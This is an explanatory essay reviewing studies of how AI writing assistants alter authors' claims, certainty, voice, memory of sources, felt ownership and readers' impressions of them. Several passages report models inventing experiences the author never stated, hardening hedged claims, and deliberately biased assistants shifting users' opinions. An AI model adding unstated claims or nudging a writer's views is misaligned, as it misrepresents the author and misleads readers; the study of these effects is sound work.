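A third student's text began with a car crash that injured some of her roommate's friends on their way to a birthday celebration. GPT-5-mini added things that only the student could have known. One version says the accident "has haunted me". Another attributes it partly to impaired judgement, which the student had only hinted at as a general cause of crashes. The expanded version describes "how ordinary that trip felt", although the student wasn't in the car. Like "I was surprised by this result", these are claims about the author's own experience that she never made.

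The study by Abdulhai and colleagues is good evidence that models change arguments when they have room to rewrite, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they are simply asked to correct grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues stress that even grammar-only instructions changed the meaning significantly, but those prompts also contained the expert's comments on claims, evidence and reasoning, so the model was given advice on improving the argument as well as an instruction to revise the grammar. Without the comments, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far. The prompt for "minimal" edits was also misnamed, since it told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

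### Peer reviews

Professionals might be more careful than people writing essays for a few dollars. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore looked at reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, where a detector had classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as machine-generated. They took about 9,000 papers that had one generated and one human review, and used a model to list the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned.

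The average score was 4.43 in the generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. (The study's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.) The generated reviews listed lack of clarity as a weakness 58% less often than the human reviews did, and reproducibility as a strength more than twice as often.

Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the result. Differences between reviewers might, since those who generate reviews with a model may have different priorities anyway. There are no human drafts to compare with the generated reviews, so this analysis can't show that a model changed what any reviewer meant. It does suggest that if a reviewer has a model write the whole review, the conference gets different priorities under that reviewer's name.

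### How to measure a change of meaning

To measure how far an essay had moved, Abdulhai and colleagues used sentence embeddings. An embedding program converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. A common way to compare two vectors *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

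The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 if they point in the same direction and is close to 0 for unrelated texts. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced the vectors to the two dimensions along which the essays varied most, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. A long arrow means a large change, and parallel arrows mean the essays changed in similar ways.

An arrow can't show whether the change matters or whether the author wanted it. The student who wrote about the crash was wary of self-driving cars in the first draft but listed points on both sides. In the revision, the student changed the thesis, arguing outright that society shouldn't popularise them. In the made-up example, by contrast, nearly all the words stay the same, so the two versions would probably have almost identical embeddings. Embeddings can also change when the style changes but the claims stay the same.

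*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, April 2026) used the same embedding program and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Van Nuenen had models rewrite personal stories and found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. He took this to confirm that the models had changed the stories' form rather than their content. Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. A rewritten story is far closer to its original than to a random story, while a model's revision of an essay is further from the first draft than the student's own revision. Neither comparison shows whether a revision kept a particular qualification, such as "perhaps".

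Researchers often ask another model to judge whether a rewrite kept the meaning, and this can fail in the same way. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one deliberate change to each of 80 passages, such as turning "often" into "always". Four models then judged whether the meaning was the same. When nothing else had changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When a model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, it approved 60 of 77, in one case while noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Adding a short checklist of things to compare, including qualifiers, frequency and causation, cut its wrong approvals to 1 of 78. The same checklist would have caught all three changes to the colleague's analysis.

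### Do models make claims firmer or more cautious?

Editing by a model sometimes preserves the author's meaning and sometimes changes it, depending on the original sentence and on what the user asked for. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. The percentages are approximate because a model judged the paraphrases, and the people who checked its judgements often disagreed with each other.

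Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the tentative scientific sentences firmer, but they also weakened 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a sentence that already sounds certain can't become much more so. This pattern helps explain how a model can turn "may" into "is" for one author and "proving" into "suggest" for another.

The instruction matters at least as much. In tests reported in *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models were asked to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. All 45 of their revisions strengthened claims or removed hedges. With stricter rules about sticking to the evidence, roughly 60% did. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, is old by now, but authors still make this kind of request.

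*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models with the opposite request. The researchers gave the models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications.

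Many of the retractions were improvements. Two PhD students compared a set of GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. They also agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. So a model can make a paper more accurate while making it a worse record of what its authors believed. A reader who sees "we therefore do not claim" will credit the authors with caution they may not have shown.

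*SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts in machine learning and language processing from before and after the arrival of LLMs. Words like "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent, while the frequency of assertive words like "demonstrate" stayed the same. Models removing hedges could explain this pattern, but a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

### What a narrator's irregularities show

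Van Nuenen studied 300 stories, including transcribed oral histories, written recollections and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three instructions: improve it, rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice. Van Nuenen then measured 13 features of style. When simply asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction.

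On average, the improved stories had 31% fewer contractions, 9% fewer first-person pronouns and two-thirds more commas. Their words were longer and more varied. The share with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Plain reports of action such as "I walked" and words such as "because" became rarer, while phrases like "looking back" and abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common.

None of this necessarily makes a story false, but readers of personal stories also learn from how the narrator tells them. One narrator described a recent break-up in long, run-on sentences and ended with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 divided the account into tidy sentences and ended with "I cannot stop crying". The facts are almost the same, but the original sounds like someone still overwhelmed, while the rewrite sounds like someone who has had time to think it over.

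Hesitation can show that a narrator hasn't made up her mind about what happened, and repetition can show what she keeps coming back to. A "because" shows how she connected two events, a link that "realization" leaves out. Each of these signs is weak evidence by itself, since a run-on sentence may only mean that someone was typing quickly. But a stranger reading the story has little other evidence, and after a rewrite these signs may reflect the model's habits. Van Nuenen also cautions that nobody yet knows which of the measured changes readers notice.

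Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made their changes about a third smaller on average. The instruction prevented additions better than removals, and it sometimes backfired. One narrator "became worried" about a stranger online and sent them a message. Claude, told to preserve the author's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay. Claude invented these feelings, which is a good reason to doubt that high similarity scores mean the content survived.

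### Can authors put their own style back?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit a model's draft to sound like themselves. In April 2026, they gave 81 people writing tasks where this mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some tasks, the participants gave the details to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and edited its draft. For others, they wrote alone.

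Baumler and colleagues compared the texts using an embedding program trained to recognise authors by their style. When tested on the texts people had written alone, it picked the right author from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Editing made the model's drafts somewhat more like the participant's own writing and less like the model's. The drafts' similarity to the participant's own style increased more than their similarity to other people's. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Another, editing an apology to a friend, changed "I felt you dismissed my worries" to "I (wrongly) felt you dismissed my worries". The draft already included an apology for shouting at the friend, and by adding the word the participant also admitted that the feeling behind the shouting was mistaken.

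Even so, the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the participants' unassisted writing. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled what the same person had written alone. Yet the participants felt that their edited texts represented their personal style just as well as the texts they had written without help, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work from a model's draft for such writing in future.

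The participants may have overlooked some of the model's habits, or the program may have detected habits that don't matter to them. The comparison was also somewhat biased against the edited texts, because each person's unassisted writing came from different tasks, and people probably don't write vows the way they write apologies. The study measured style, so it doesn't show that anyone's vows expressed something they didn't mean. It does give some support to Habryka's worry about vouching, because an author's feeling that a text sounds like her is only a rough guide to whether it does.

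### Which kinds of help preserve meaning best?

The evidence broadly supports the order of the ladder in the first section. When GPT-5-mini edited the students' essays without the expert's comments, its grammar edits moved them by 0.05 on the embedding measure, its rewrites by 0.24 and its expansions by 0.36. So proofreading is the safest kind of help, especially if the author gives the model nothing else to act on. Polishing by current models also looks fairly safe for technical prose. In Liao and colleagues' comparison of prompts, models asked to polish a text still softened 3% to 11% of the authors' claims, but models asked to prepare it for review usually softened far more.

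Cleaning up dictation is riskier than its place on the ladder suggests. The author has supplied nearly all the words, but models change spoken language the most. In van Nuenen's study, the transcribed oral histories lost more contractions than any other kind of story. The models in that study had instructions to improve or rewrite the stories, so asking a model only to add punctuation and remove false starts would presumably do less damage.

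Rewriting a full draft can change any of its claims, and expanding bullet points requires the model to add its own claims. Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology findings, it had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. When Belem and colleagues told a model to preserve certainty and gave it two other instructions, the share of altered scientific paraphrases fell only from 51% to 40%.

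Authors can also use a model for information or advice and write the text themselves. This approach isn't on the ladder, but it did well in the essay experiment. For authors who want a rewrite, Kaliutau recommends keeping the original sentence beside the edited one wherever the exact claim matters.

### Human editors change meaning too

This problem predates language models. Speechwriters can lose the original sentiment over successive drafts, and press officers and journalists have long overstated research. In a 2014 study of health news by Sumner and colleagues, which Kaliutau cites, 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not.

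There is some evidence that models change the certainty of a claim more often than human writers do. When Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings as news, 44% to 75% of the results differed in certainty from the source, compared with 24% of news reports that people had written about the same findings. But the journalists had their own aims and may have known more than the one sentence the models received, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

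The student essays don't settle the matter either. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising their own work, where a changed thesis means only that the student changed her mind. Nobody gave the essays to a human editor with the same instructions. Some editors would surely have rewritten them heavily, and some would have got the argument wrong.

A good editor who isn't sure what a sentence means can ask the author, though. The colleague's editor, for example, could ask her whether the import had found the duplicates or created them. A model could ask too, but in these experiments the researchers mostly gave it a text and an instruction and used whatever it returned.

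## Do authors understand and believe what a model helped them write?

An author can start with a model's draft that doesn't say what she thinks and end up agreeing with all of it. Comparing the draft with her notes would show that the claims differ, but not that she has changed her mind. She could also post a draft that matches her views exactly and be unable to explain it. To find out what an author understands and believes, researchers have to study her as well as the text.

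### Is writing a way of thinking?

*Writing is thinking* (jamescosullivan) disputes a common claim by people who have a model write for them, that the idea was theirs and the model only expressed it. It argues that nobody has a complete idea before finding the words for it. Before that, a person has a hunch that something about a topic is interesting. A hunch is compatible with thousands of different texts, many of which contradict each other, and a writer finds out which she can defend by trying to write one. If a model gives her one of these texts, she can't tell whether she would have reached it herself.

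The colleague who recommends moving the customer records may begin with only a feeling that the move makes sense. The written case could be that the new supplier is cheaper, or that it is more expensive but reliable enough to be worth the money. If she writes the analysis herself, she has to look at the prices and decide which argument to make. If she asks a model to make the case for moving, the model will choose an argument for her, and she may never notice that there was a choice to make.

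Someone who dictates still forms the sentences, hears them and revises them, as jamescosullivan points out. Dictation is therefore a weaker counterexample than it looks, even though nobody doubts that Milton, who dictated *Paradise Lost*, was its author. Henry James's style changed when he began dictating his novels, and the essay treats this as evidence that a change in how people compose changes what they think. Dictation certainly changed his sentences, but it is harder to show that it changed his thoughts.

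Experiments support a more modest claim. *Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) cites a review of 56 school experiments in which writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. But Fourie, an economist, argues that "writing" covers at least seven tasks, and that an author can hand over some and keep others. One task is putting settled content into grammatical sentences, and another is making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect. A researcher who needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one may lose little by delegating the sentences, provided she has already worked out her account of the evidence.

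Fourie expresses this in a small model of how an author's judgement *J* changes from one period to the next:

J(t+1) = (1 − δ) J(t) + L(g, r, v, f; J(t))

Judgement fades at the rate δ, and the function *L* gives the amount rebuilt by four activities (generating one's own account (*g*), revising (*r*), verifying claims against the sources (*v*) and getting feedback (*f*)). *g* falls if a language model forms the first account of a problem, but it need not fall if the model only rewords an account the author has already formed. The four activities are assumptions rather than estimates, so the equation can't be used to predict how much judgement anyone will lose. It is useful for showing what Grawitch's distinction between handing over the wording and handing over the substance could mean for the author's judgement.

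His main example is a historian with an archive and two possible explanations, one familiar from the literature and another that accounts for an awkward document the familiar one can't explain. If she asks a model for a draft before stating the problem in her own words, it will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can edit the draft as much as she likes, but she is now comparing revisions with a finished text instead of constructing an explanation from the archive.

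Fourie predicts that a scholar who has the draft in front of her will tend to favour alternatives that resemble it. He also expects her to stop looking sooner than she would want to on reflection, because replacing an adequate draft takes hard work now and the benefit comes later. Nobody has tested either prediction on scholars, as Fourie acknowledges. Some related evidence comes from a 1991 experiment outside writing, in which engineers who had seen an example solution copied its flaws even though the researchers had warned them about these.

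Both essays hold that putting a problem into words for the first time is part of thinking about it, but they differ over whether the rest of the composing can be separated from the thinking. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that it can't, because authors discover the details of an argument only by writing them out, and often discover a flaw in its foundations as well. Fourie admits that he can't fully answer this argument. He limits his case for drafting with a model to work where composing and judging affect each other only weakly, such as describing a settled method. The colleague could therefore let a model write up the price comparison, but she should write out the argument about risk herself.

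### What authors remember and can explain

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on how well authors understand text they wrote with a model's help, reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They recruited 60 people, mostly students, from five universities around Boston, and reported results for 54. Each of these participants wrote three short essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each, on questions such as "Should we always think before we speak?" A third could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a third could search the web without AI, and a third had no help.

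In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In the first session, when participants didn't expect the question, none of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with 15 of the 18 web searchers and 16 of the 18 unaided writers. The gap shrank once participants knew the question was coming. In the second session, 14 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with 16 in each of the other groups, and in the third session 12 ChatGPT users did.

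Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on* Kosmyna's paper, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also noticed that Kosmyna's paper contradicts itself about which group quoted better in the fourth session, when 18 participants returned and switched between using ChatGPT and writing alone. The web searchers did as well as the unaided writers, which suggests that outside help doesn't harm memory in general. A model's sentences may also be harder to quote simply because they are more complex.

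They also object that reciting a sentence is poor evidence of understanding. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would have been much better evidence, but the paper doesn't report how well they did. The recordings of brain activity don't show how well participants understood their arguments either. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, but Kosmyna said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean that someone is overwhelmed.

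Later studies of tasks other than essay writing support the general pattern. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students who used ChatGPT did better on a programming task and finished sooner, but remembered less of the material both immediately and at a follow-up. The students without AI spent longer on the task, which may explain some of the difference in memory. Fourie describes a much larger experiment, published in 2025, with almost a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 performed 48% better, but after losing access they scored 17% below students who had never had it. A version that gave guidance instead of direct answers raised performance by 127% and largely prevented the later loss.

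Solving equations is different from writing an analysis, so we can infer little about the colleague from the size of these effects. But the mathematics experiment shows that the same help can improve people's work and leave them less able to do it alone, and that this depends on whether the software does the thinking for them.

A proper test of whether an author understands her text would take the model away, wait a day or two, and ask questions that she couldn't answer by repeating the text. Fourie proposes something similar for scholars, measuring what they can do unaided, on new problems and after a delay. For the colleague's analysis, someone might ask:

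- Why should the billing records wait?
- Which of the prices would have to change for the old supplier to be the better choice?
- Would she still recommend the move if the trial import had found 4,000 duplicates and not 400?

She could answer the first question by remembering a sentence of the draft. To answer the other two, she has to know how the parts of the argument depend on each other. "I'd have to ask the engineers" is a good reply if she can also explain how their answer would affect her recommendation. Authors who had no help should face the same questions. As jamescosullivan says about grant applications, people can write boilerplate by hand and still struggle to defend a single sentence of it. None of these studies reports such a test for an argument in prose, so they don't show how often authors who worked with a model would pass it.

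### Remembering whose idea it was

An author may understand an idea and still forget where she got it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each solution. Participants did each step alone for some problems and with a chatbot for others. A week later, they tried to remember where each idea and sentence had come from.

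Participants were worst at remembering sources when they and the chatbot had shared the work. When the chatbot supplied an idea and the participant wrote the sentence about it, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. When the participant had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. For a hypothetical participant who correctly identifies the source of 90% of the ideas she worked on entirely alone, that would mean about 31% in the first case and 56% in the second. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

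Expanding bullet points and rewriting a rough draft are both mixed work of this kind. So if a reader asks the colleague whether a particular point was hers, she may answer confidently and honestly but be wrong, either taking credit for the model's point or crediting the model with one of her own.

### What makes a text feel like one's own

People who use a model usually claim less of the result as their own. In the first session of Kosmyna's experiment, 9 of the 18 ChatGPT users said the essay was fully theirs and 3 said it wasn't theirs at all, while 16 of the 18 unaided writers claimed full ownership. The programming students who used ChatGPT credited themselves with 45% of their code, compared with 81% for those who worked without it. Stanković and colleagues point out that such answers may accurately reflect how much of the work people did themselves.

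Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested whether the design of a writing tool can change writers' feeling that a text is their own. They had 176 people write a business email alone, a project proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model, presented as a writing coach called Emma. Each suggestion was one sentence long and appeared only when the writer asked for it. After each task, participants rated how much the text felt like their own, including how responsible for it and connected to it they felt.

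Ownership on a seven-point scale was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. The coach clearly didn't restore the sense of ownership people had when writing alone. Its effect is otherwise hard to judge, because people always wrote the cover letter with the coach and the proposal without it, and they may feel differently about the two kinds of document.

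A comparison within the same experiment is cleaner. The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to supply a sample of their writing. GPT-4o described the sample's style in five characteristics, and the tool then requested suggestions that matched them. This raised participants' sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the share of the text that came from the model by about five percentage points, from roughly 30%.

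So felt ownership partly reflects how familiar the wording sounds, which has little to do with who thought of the content. It may also reflect how much of the content came from the author. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of a story when they had written a longer prompt for it, and a longer prompt presumably contains more of the author's own ideas. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with postcards written entirely by an AI. The senders felt little ownership of the messages but didn't name the AI as the author, a pattern the researchers called the "AI Ghostwriter Effect".

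### When suggestions change the writer's opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a writing assistant can change what its user thinks. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions participants gave in a survey afterwards.

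*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On a five-point scale, participants who saw biased suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to the model's position than those who wrote unaided.

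Other participants saw the same arguments as a fixed text, and their opinions moved less, so reading the arguments explains only part of the effect. Most people who wrote with the assistant thought its suggestions were balanced. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no measurable difference.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of how suggestions have this effect. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a similar assistant, again based on GPT-3, and then reviewed a replay of each session with its writer. The assistant offered a continuation whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, and writers tend to use such pauses to work out what to say next. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

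Bhat and colleagues conclude that the suggestions replaced the question "What do I think about this?" with "Do I agree with this suggestion?", which is much easier to answer. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Two at first read each suggestion, but later accepted some without reading to the end. Participants also admired the prose, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines this preference for AI writing on a larger scale. Even a writer who disliked the suggestions spent time arguing against them, so the assistant still influenced which topics came up.

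Editing didn't necessarily undo the model's influence. One participant accepted "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because they doubted that the benefits outweighed the harms. The remaining text, "social media is good for society", expresses no doubt.

To see whether this happened more widely, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay, and multiplied the odds that it appeared in the writer's own sentences by 1.65. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what people had already typed, so someone who had started writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. But writers were randomly assigned to the positive or the critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about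 noticeably different topics, which their prior interests can't explain.

The researchers in all of these experiments deliberately biased the assistant. An ordinary model may lean less strongly, or lean different ways on different issues. The opinion surveys followed the writing task, so they don't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later. Many people now ask for a whole draft at once. This could influence them more, because the draft contains more of the model's choices, or less, because they put less effort into it.

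### Sincere beliefs that came from the model

Suppose the colleague had never thought about the risk of losing records during the move. She reads in the model's draft that the risk is acceptable, sees nothing wrong with the claim, adds an example from an earlier move that went well, and posts the analysis. By then she believes the claim, so she isn't lying, and a reader would be right to infer that she believes it.

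The reader will probably also infer, wrongly, that she weighed the risk and found it small. She only asked herself whether a sentence about the risk sounded right. Her example makes the mistake more likely because it looks like the experience that led her to the conclusion, but she looked for it after accepting the conclusion. The example may have affected her too. Bhat and colleagues connect their findings with research on self-persuasion, in which arguments people develop themselves influence them more than arguments from others. One of their participants accepted a general sentence about how social media connects people, then wrote about personal experience to explain why it was true.

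A belief can belong to an author even if a model supplied it, since most beliefs come from other people. Someone who gets an opinion about the death penalty from a newspaper column still holds that opinion, and nobody calls her insincere for repeating it. But she usually knows where she got it and can say so, which lets others allow for the column's slant. The participants in these experiments often couldn't have done that, because they misremembered which ideas were theirs or didn't notice that the suggestions favoured one side. They also felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, although they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

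The colleague can still find better grounds for her belief by asking the engineers how often records go missing and what it costs to recover them. If their answers support the sentence, it hardly matters that a model wrote it first. She could also write down her own view before she opens the model, as Fourie recommends. He warns that this may not protect her from the draft's influence, because in a related experiment on persuasive stories, people who reasoned privately beforehand were almost as easy to persuade. But she would have a dated note of her original view, and if her view of the risk had changed by the time she finished, she could ask herself why.

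## What do readers wrongly infer about authors who use a model?

The colleague's dated note can show her how her view changed, but her readers see only the finished analysis. If they don't know that a model helped, they will take the confident tone and orderly detail as hers. A perception distortion is a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and how they see her through text she wrote alone. To measure one, researchers need both kinds of text from each writer, and readers who don't know which is which.

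Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected such pairs from almost 3,000 people for *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. A later version, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, added two studies to the original three.

### Two paragraphs from each writer

The main study ran in June and July 2025 with 1,501 UK adults, whom the researchers recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Each of them gave an opinion on three political proposals drawn at random from a pool of 100, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposal, the procedure was the same:

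1. The writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100.
2. She listed at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. She wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. A model received her rating, her bullet points or her paragraph, and wrote a paragraph of its own.
5. She edited the model's paragraph until she felt it reflected her opinion.
6. She chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone.

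The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used at the time. A separate group of 10,017 readers then each rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, covering the writer's opinion, personality, emotions and background as well as the quality of the writing. The researchers didn't tell the readers who had written the paragraphs or mention AI.

Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were small. They preferred the model's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so saving effort can't explain that preference. About half of those who preferred the model's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

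The main comparison included the writers' edits and left out the cases where they preferred their own paragraph, because people probably wouldn't send a text they liked less. The results were much the same with those cases included.

### More confident, better informed and better educated

When authors had AI help, readers' impressions of them changed on all 29 attributes. The table gives some of the changes, and those in points are on a scale from 0 to 100.

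| What readers judged | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +22.7 points |
| How optimistic the writer was | +9.5 points |
| How clear the paragraph was | +9.0 points |
| How confident the writer was | +7.4 points |
| How extreme the writer's opinion was | +4.3 points |
| How angry the writer was | −3.2 points |
| How open the writer was to changing her view | −0.7 points |
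| The writer's level of education | odds ratio 5.3 |
| The writer's income | odds ratio 4.4 |
| Whether the writer was a native English speaker | odds ratio 4.1 |
| Whether the writer was White | odds ratio 1.1 |

A shift of 7 or 8 points is modest compared with how much individual ratings vary. Ratings of confidence for the human paragraphs had a standard deviation of 24.1 points, so a shift of 7.4 points is a little under a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an AI-assisted paragraph would be higher than one of a human paragraph about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Someone reading a single post would hardly notice this, but it matters more to someone who reads hundreds of applications, some written with AI and some without.

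The odds ratio of 5.3 for education is a much larger effect, but it multiplies the odds that readers thought a writer had a degree, not the number of writers they thought had one. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If a reader would give a writer a 30% chance of having a degree based on her own paragraph, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 5.3 gives 2.27, which is a chance of 69%. The odds ratio of 1.1 for seeming White would raise an 80% chance only to about 81%. With 2.9 million ratings, even a change this small is statistically significant.

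AI made the UK writers seem more extreme, while heavy users of a model in the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues produced more neutral essays. These findings appear to conflict, but the UK writers had to give the model a rating, some reasons or a finished argument, whereas the writers in the essay experiment could ask for an essay without giving an opinion. A model may well write a neutral essay for someone who hasn't taken a side and a one-sided essay for someone who has.

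AI also made the writers look more alike. Readers' ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes, and the standard deviation for confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. A manager couldn't restore these differences by marking everyone down a little to correct for the average shift. If a hesitant employee and a certain one post in the same assured style, she has less evidence for deciding which of them to question further.

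The results differed little between models. The average change across the 20 attributes rated in points was 8.4 for both Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek, and no two models significantly changed the same attribute in opposite directions.

### How much the writer supplies

The distortion was largest when writers gave the model the least material. It averaged 10.2 points when the model had only the rating and 9.8 when the model had the bullet points. When the model had the whole paragraph, the distortion averaged 5.9 points if the researchers told it to "improve" the text and 4.5 if they told it to "rewrite" the text.

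Giving the model a writer's bullet points helped surprisingly little. The bullet points contained her actual reasons, but readers' impressions of her were almost as far off as when the model had only a number. Readers seem to infer much about a person from how she puts her reasons together and how strongly she states them, which bullet points mostly leave out.

Bullet points were the worst input for extremity. This is probably because a rating of 60 shows that the writer is only mildly in favour, whereas someone at 60 and someone at 95 could give the same two reasons. The colleague who gives a model three reasons for changing supplier takes the same risk. If she thinks the case for changing is only slightly better than the case for staying, she needs to tell the model so and then check that the draft reflects this.

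### Do writers mind?

Writers welcomed some of these changes. The researchers asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that each of several possible changes was acceptable to them, such as AI making a text look more relevant. Agreement averaged 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative, but 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background.

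Writers tended to mind the largest distortions least. Röttger and colleagues think this is because developers train models to produce text that people rate highly, and people like prose that sounds well informed and upbeat. Still, the writers approved paragraphs that made them look more extreme, though most had said they didn't want that.

One explanation is that the writers didn't know this could happen. To test this, the researchers repeated the task in late 2025 with 669 new writers and showed most of them a warning before they edited the model's paragraph and again before they chose between the versions. One warning included the sentence "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme." Others mentioned the welcome effects, or both the welcome and unwelcome ones. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the model's text or preferred it.

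The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. This is reasonable for ignorance of the general risk, but a writer can accept that AI tends to make people sound extreme and still believe that her own paragraph is fine, because she can't see it as a stranger would. A stricter test would show each writer how readers had rated her two paragraphs, then let her choose again.

### Trying to fix the model's text

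Because warnings to writers had failed, the next study tried to change the models' text, specifically how extreme it made the writer's opinion seem. The study ran from December 2025 to January 2026 with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The model received every writer's input as bullet points.

The simplest remedy was to add 113 words to the model's instructions. The added text explained that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and it told the model to keep the writer's position. The distortion was 6.2 points with this text and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

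The other remedy worked better. The researchers had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and used software to pick the one that should give readers the most accurate idea of how extreme the writer was. They built the software by training two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the readers' ratings from the main study. One copy predicted where readers would place a candidate on the issue, from 0 to 100. The other looked at the writer's bullet points and predicted where readers would have placed the paragraph she would have written herself. If *s* is the prediction for the candidate and *t* the prediction for the writer's own paragraph, the candidate's excess extremity is:

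δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The software chose the candidate with the lowest penalty, *w*|δ|, where *w* was 0.688 for candidates that were too extreme and 0.448 for those that were too moderate. The researchers based these weights on how many writers had objected to each kind of error.

Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70. A candidate at 85 is 15 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 10.3. A candidate at 62 is 8 points too moderate and gets 3.6, while one at 75 is 5 points too extreme and gets 3.4, so the software picks the one at 75. (The formula measures only distance from the middle, so a candidate on the wrong side of the issue at 30 would get no penalty at all. A model working from the writer's own reasons presumably seldom produces one.)

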